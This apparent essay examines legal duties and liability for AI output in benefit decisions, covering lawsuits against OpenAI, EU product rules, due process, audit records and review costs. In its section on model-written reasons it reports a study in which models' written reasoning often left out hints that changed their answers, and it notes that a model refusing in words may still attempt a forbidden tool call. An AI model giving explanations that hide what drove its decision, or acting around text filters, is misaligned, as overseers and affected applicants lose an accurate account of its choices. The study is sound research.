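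The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI says it already has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. The cases are so new that no court has tested the claims. The states' claims may be easier to prove than the families', because a state alleging deception can focus on what OpenAI said and knew, while a family has to prove that ChatGPT caused a death.

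### Europe's new product rules

From December 9, 2026, EU member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A court must also presume a defect if the maker fails to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to.

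The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation. It therefore wouldn't apply to Moffatt's overpriced ticket, Walters's complaint or a wrongly refused benefit, though it might cover a claim like Garcia's.

European courts also face a problem similar to Judge Conway's, because information is not a product under the directive's introductory text. In a 2021 case, *VI v KRONE-Verlag*, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's highest court held that the wrong advice didn't make the printed newspaper a defective product.

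A chatbot that gave the same advice would be harder to classify. Its maker could argue that the answer was information, like the newspaper column. The injured user could reply that the software had malfunctioned, because its purpose is to produce answers. Courts will have to decide, and if they side with the maker, the directive will do little about harmful text.

### What people are owed when output decides

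The right to be heard before an output takes effect comes from the law governing decisions, not from any of these duties. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to offer people a hearing before it stopped their welfare payments. They were entitled to timely notice with reasons, a chance to present their case and question witnesses, and an impartial decision maker who stated the reasons and evidence for the decision. The court based this on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds both state and federal agencies. It has never settled whether people who are still applying for a benefit have the same protection, though many lower courts have held that they do if the law guarantees the benefit to everyone who qualifies.

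The EU's AI Act and the White House's April 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI add duties designed for software. The Act's requirements for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and courts. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt its minimum practices, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

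| Duty | EU AI Act (high-risk uses) | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people that the system makes or assists decisions about them | Due process: give notice and reasons in time to respond |
| Hearing | None in the Act | Due process: a chance to answer, more or less formal depending on the case |
| Reasons | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Due process: state the reasons and the evidence |
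| Testing | Test accuracy and examine the data for bias | Memorandum: test before use, assess the effects on civil rights, keep monitoring |
| Records | Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Federal courts review an agency's decision on its record |
| Appeal | None in the Act, but data protection law lets people contest some automated decisions | Memorandum: human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
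| Power to stop | Overseers must be able to override or halt the system | Memorandum: stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply |

Testing has to measure the error rate for each group as well as the average. Suppose that 1,000 of the benefits office's 10,000 applicants are disabled and account for 120 of the model's 300 errors, while the other 9,000 account for 180. The error rate is then 12% for disabled applicants and 2% for everyone else, although the average is 3%. The office could find this out only by checking a sample of files by hand and counting the errors for each group. It could also run the same file twice, changing only the mention of a disability, to see whether the answer changes.

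Records matter more for a language model than for a fixed formula, because running the model again may produce a different answer. To reconstruct a decision, the office needs the prompt, the exact version of the model, its settings, the full output, any tool calls and any changes the reviewer made. Without these records, a model's role in a decision can stay hidden, as ChatGPT's role in the humanities grant cancellations did at first.

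The power to stop a system is useful only if the office has planned what happens next. If switching off the model also stops payments, staff will hesitate to do it. A safer arrangement keeps existing payments going and sends new cases to officers.

### Reasons written by a model

An official who has decided a case on known grounds can have a model write the letter explaining them, as long as the official checks that the letter states them correctly. An official can also adopt a model's draft after reading it together with the evidence. In both cases, the reasons are the official's own, and the official can defend them. Heads of agencies have long adopted staff recommendations in much the same way. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court said that the one who decides must hear, but allowed assistants to sift and analyse the evidence.

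If a fully automated system uses ordinary code to refuse everyone whose income exceeds $2,000 a month, a model can write the refusal letter and the reason it gives will be true, because the office knows which rule produced the result. If the model itself chose to refuse and then wrote an explanation, nobody knows whether the explanation describes what produced the choice.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both are older models, and a hint in an exam question is not much like a benefit claim. But the experiment shows that sensible written reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

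This difference matters in American law. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), an agency has been able to defend a decision in court only on the grounds it gave at the time. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. Consumer credit rules are more explicit, requiring a lender that turns someone down to accurately describe the factors it considered.

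People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them, as the judges in the war-crimes experiment seem to have done. Courts generally refuse to question officials about their private thinking, so an official's written reasons may get the benefit of the doubt. A model's reasons deserve less trust, partly because the office can test a model in ways that nobody can test an official.

Suppose a letter says the office refused an application because a payslip was missing. The office can add the payslip, run the file through the model 20 times, and count the refusals. If the model approves every time, the stated reason probably mattered. If it still refuses every time, either the missing payslip had no effect or the letter left out another sufficient reason. Either way, the applicant got an inadequate explanation and would have wasted time finding the payslip. An office that can't run such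 tests should have an officer decide the case and supply the reasons.

### Care for five uses

The table lists precautions by how an office uses the output. Each row's precautions add to those in the rows above it where the same danger is present.

| Use | Example in the benefits office | Main danger | Suitable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A claimant talks to a chatbot about being in debt | Distress, false beliefs or encouragement to self-harm | Say that it is an AI system; test long conversations; protect children; offer a route to human help |
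| Advice | The chatbot explains how to appeal | People reasonably rely on a wrong answer | Check answers against current rules; link to the rule; correct mistakes and make up for them where the law allows |
| Draft | The model summarises a file or writes a letter | Invented facts or missing ones | Give the officer the original file and time to read it; make the officer responsible for the text |
| Recommendation | The model suggests "refuse" | Reviewers approve wrong suggestions | Tell the applicant; have officers form a view first; test for errors by group; record overrides; allow appeals |
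| Automatic action | Software issues the refusal or stops a payment | Harm occurs before anyone notices | Limit the possible actions in code; give notice and a chance to respond first; log every step; provide quick human review and a way to stop the system |

The rows are not ranked by danger. A conversation with a suicidal teenager can do far more harm than software that automatically confirms receipt of a form. The use determines which precautions can help, and higher stakes justify more effort on them. Text filters, for instance, are a poor safeguard for automatic actions, since a model that refuses in words may still attempt the forbidden tool call.

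### What careful review is worth

American judges often explain negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was on board to look after it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if its burden, *B*, was less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

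a precaution is due when *B* < *P* × *L*

In the benefits office, careful review cuts wrongful refusals from 240 to 60. Suppose this review costs an extra $8 per application and each wrongful refusal costs a family $3,000.

- Cost of careful review: 10,000 × $8 = $80,000
- Loss it prevents: 180 × $3,000 = $540,000

For a single application, *P* is 180 ÷ 10,000, or 1.8%, and *P* × *L* is $54, compared with a burden of $8. Careful review would still be worth its cost if it prevented only 27 of the 180 wrongful refusals, or if it prevented all 180 but each would have cost a family only $450.

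The same calculation limits how many reviewers are required. If a second careful reviewer also caught 80% of the remaining errors, they would prevent another 48 wrongful refusals, saving $144,000 for a further $80,000. A third would prevent about 10 more, saving roughly $29,000 for another $80,000, so the formula wouldn't require a third. The second reviewer would probably catch fewer than 80%, because the remaining errors are ones a careful person has already missed.

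The result depends heavily on what counts as a loss. The $3,000 might cover the missed payments but not an eviction that follows from them. The calculation also leaves out correct grants that reviewers mistakenly overturn. A government office may be immune from negligence suits, in which case the formula can still guide good practice but doesn't make the office liable for damages.

### Why a fair procedure doesn't depend on the sum

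Suppose each wrongful refusal cost a family only $400. Careful review would then cost $80,000 and prevent $72,000 of losses, so the formula would no longer require it. But that wouldn't mean the office could refuse people without notice, reasons or a chance to reply.

*Carey v. Piphus* (1978) concerned two students whom Chicago schools had suspended without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held that they could recover a token sum of up to one dollar even if the suspensions were justified and the lack of a hearing had caused them no other injury. It said the right to due process doesn't depend on whether the person would have won. The office owes an explanation to a family it refused for good reasons just as much as to one it refused by mistake.

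Cost affects how elaborate the procedure must be. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. The Supreme Court used this test to decide that the government could stop disability benefits before a full hearing if recipients could respond in writing first and have a hearing later. The test resembles Hand's formula, but courts use it to choose a procedure for a whole class of cases, and an office can't use it to show that a particular claimant isn't worth hearing.

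There is also a practical reason to keep the two apart. The office's figure of 300 errors depends on discovering mistakes, and appeals are one of the main ways to do that. If people don't receive reasons or can't appeal, the office will record fewer errors, and the formula will seem to justify even less care.

### When care costs people a better decision

The most serious objection to heavy duties is that delay and human error also hurt people. An applicant who qualifies for support but waits three months for it is harmed, even though no court case will record it. If an accurate model could have approved the application in a minute, the rule requiring a person to read it first caused part of that harm.

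At the benefits office, careful review saves $460,000 after its cost, but it can still do more harm than good if it delays grants. Suppose the model suggests 7,000 grants and 3,000 refusals, and careful review delays each grant by a week. If a week's wait costs each family $70, the delay costs $490,000, which is $30,000 more than the review saves.

The office could avoid most of this by approving the 7,000 grants automatically and reviewing only the suggested refusals. Review would then cost $24,000 and still prevent all 180 wrongful refusals. The office would have to check a sample of the grants, because a family that has to repay money it wasn't entitled to may be worse off than if it had never received it. But the example suggests many of the delays people blame on safeguards come from applying them to every case.

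The objection is stronger when a model is more accurate than the people who would review it, as GPT-5 seemed to be in the car-accident case. If those people could overrule the model, their mistakes would harm applicants. This is a reason not to have a person redo every decision. It hardly applies to notice, records, testing and appeals, which cost little per case and are how an office would learn that its model was more accurate.

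Michigan's unemployment agency made fast decisions without those protections. Between 2013 and 2015, it used a system called MiDAS, which was not a language model, to accuse people of fraud automatically. The state demanded repayment with heavy penalties and seized wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed more than 22,000 of the automatic findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. Many of the accused had never seen the online notice that gave them a chance to reply.

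Some duties are still poorly designed. Documentation and testing cost roughly the same whether an office handles 500 applications or 500,000, so they burden small offices most. Small offices that use the same model for the same task could share the results of one test. The law also often requires evidence about a new system that nobody collected about the old one. An office that tests its model on 500 past files could give the same files to its officers without telling them the model's answers. If the officers wrongly refuse twice as many people as the model does, the office should count the additional wrongful refusals as a harm of not using the model.
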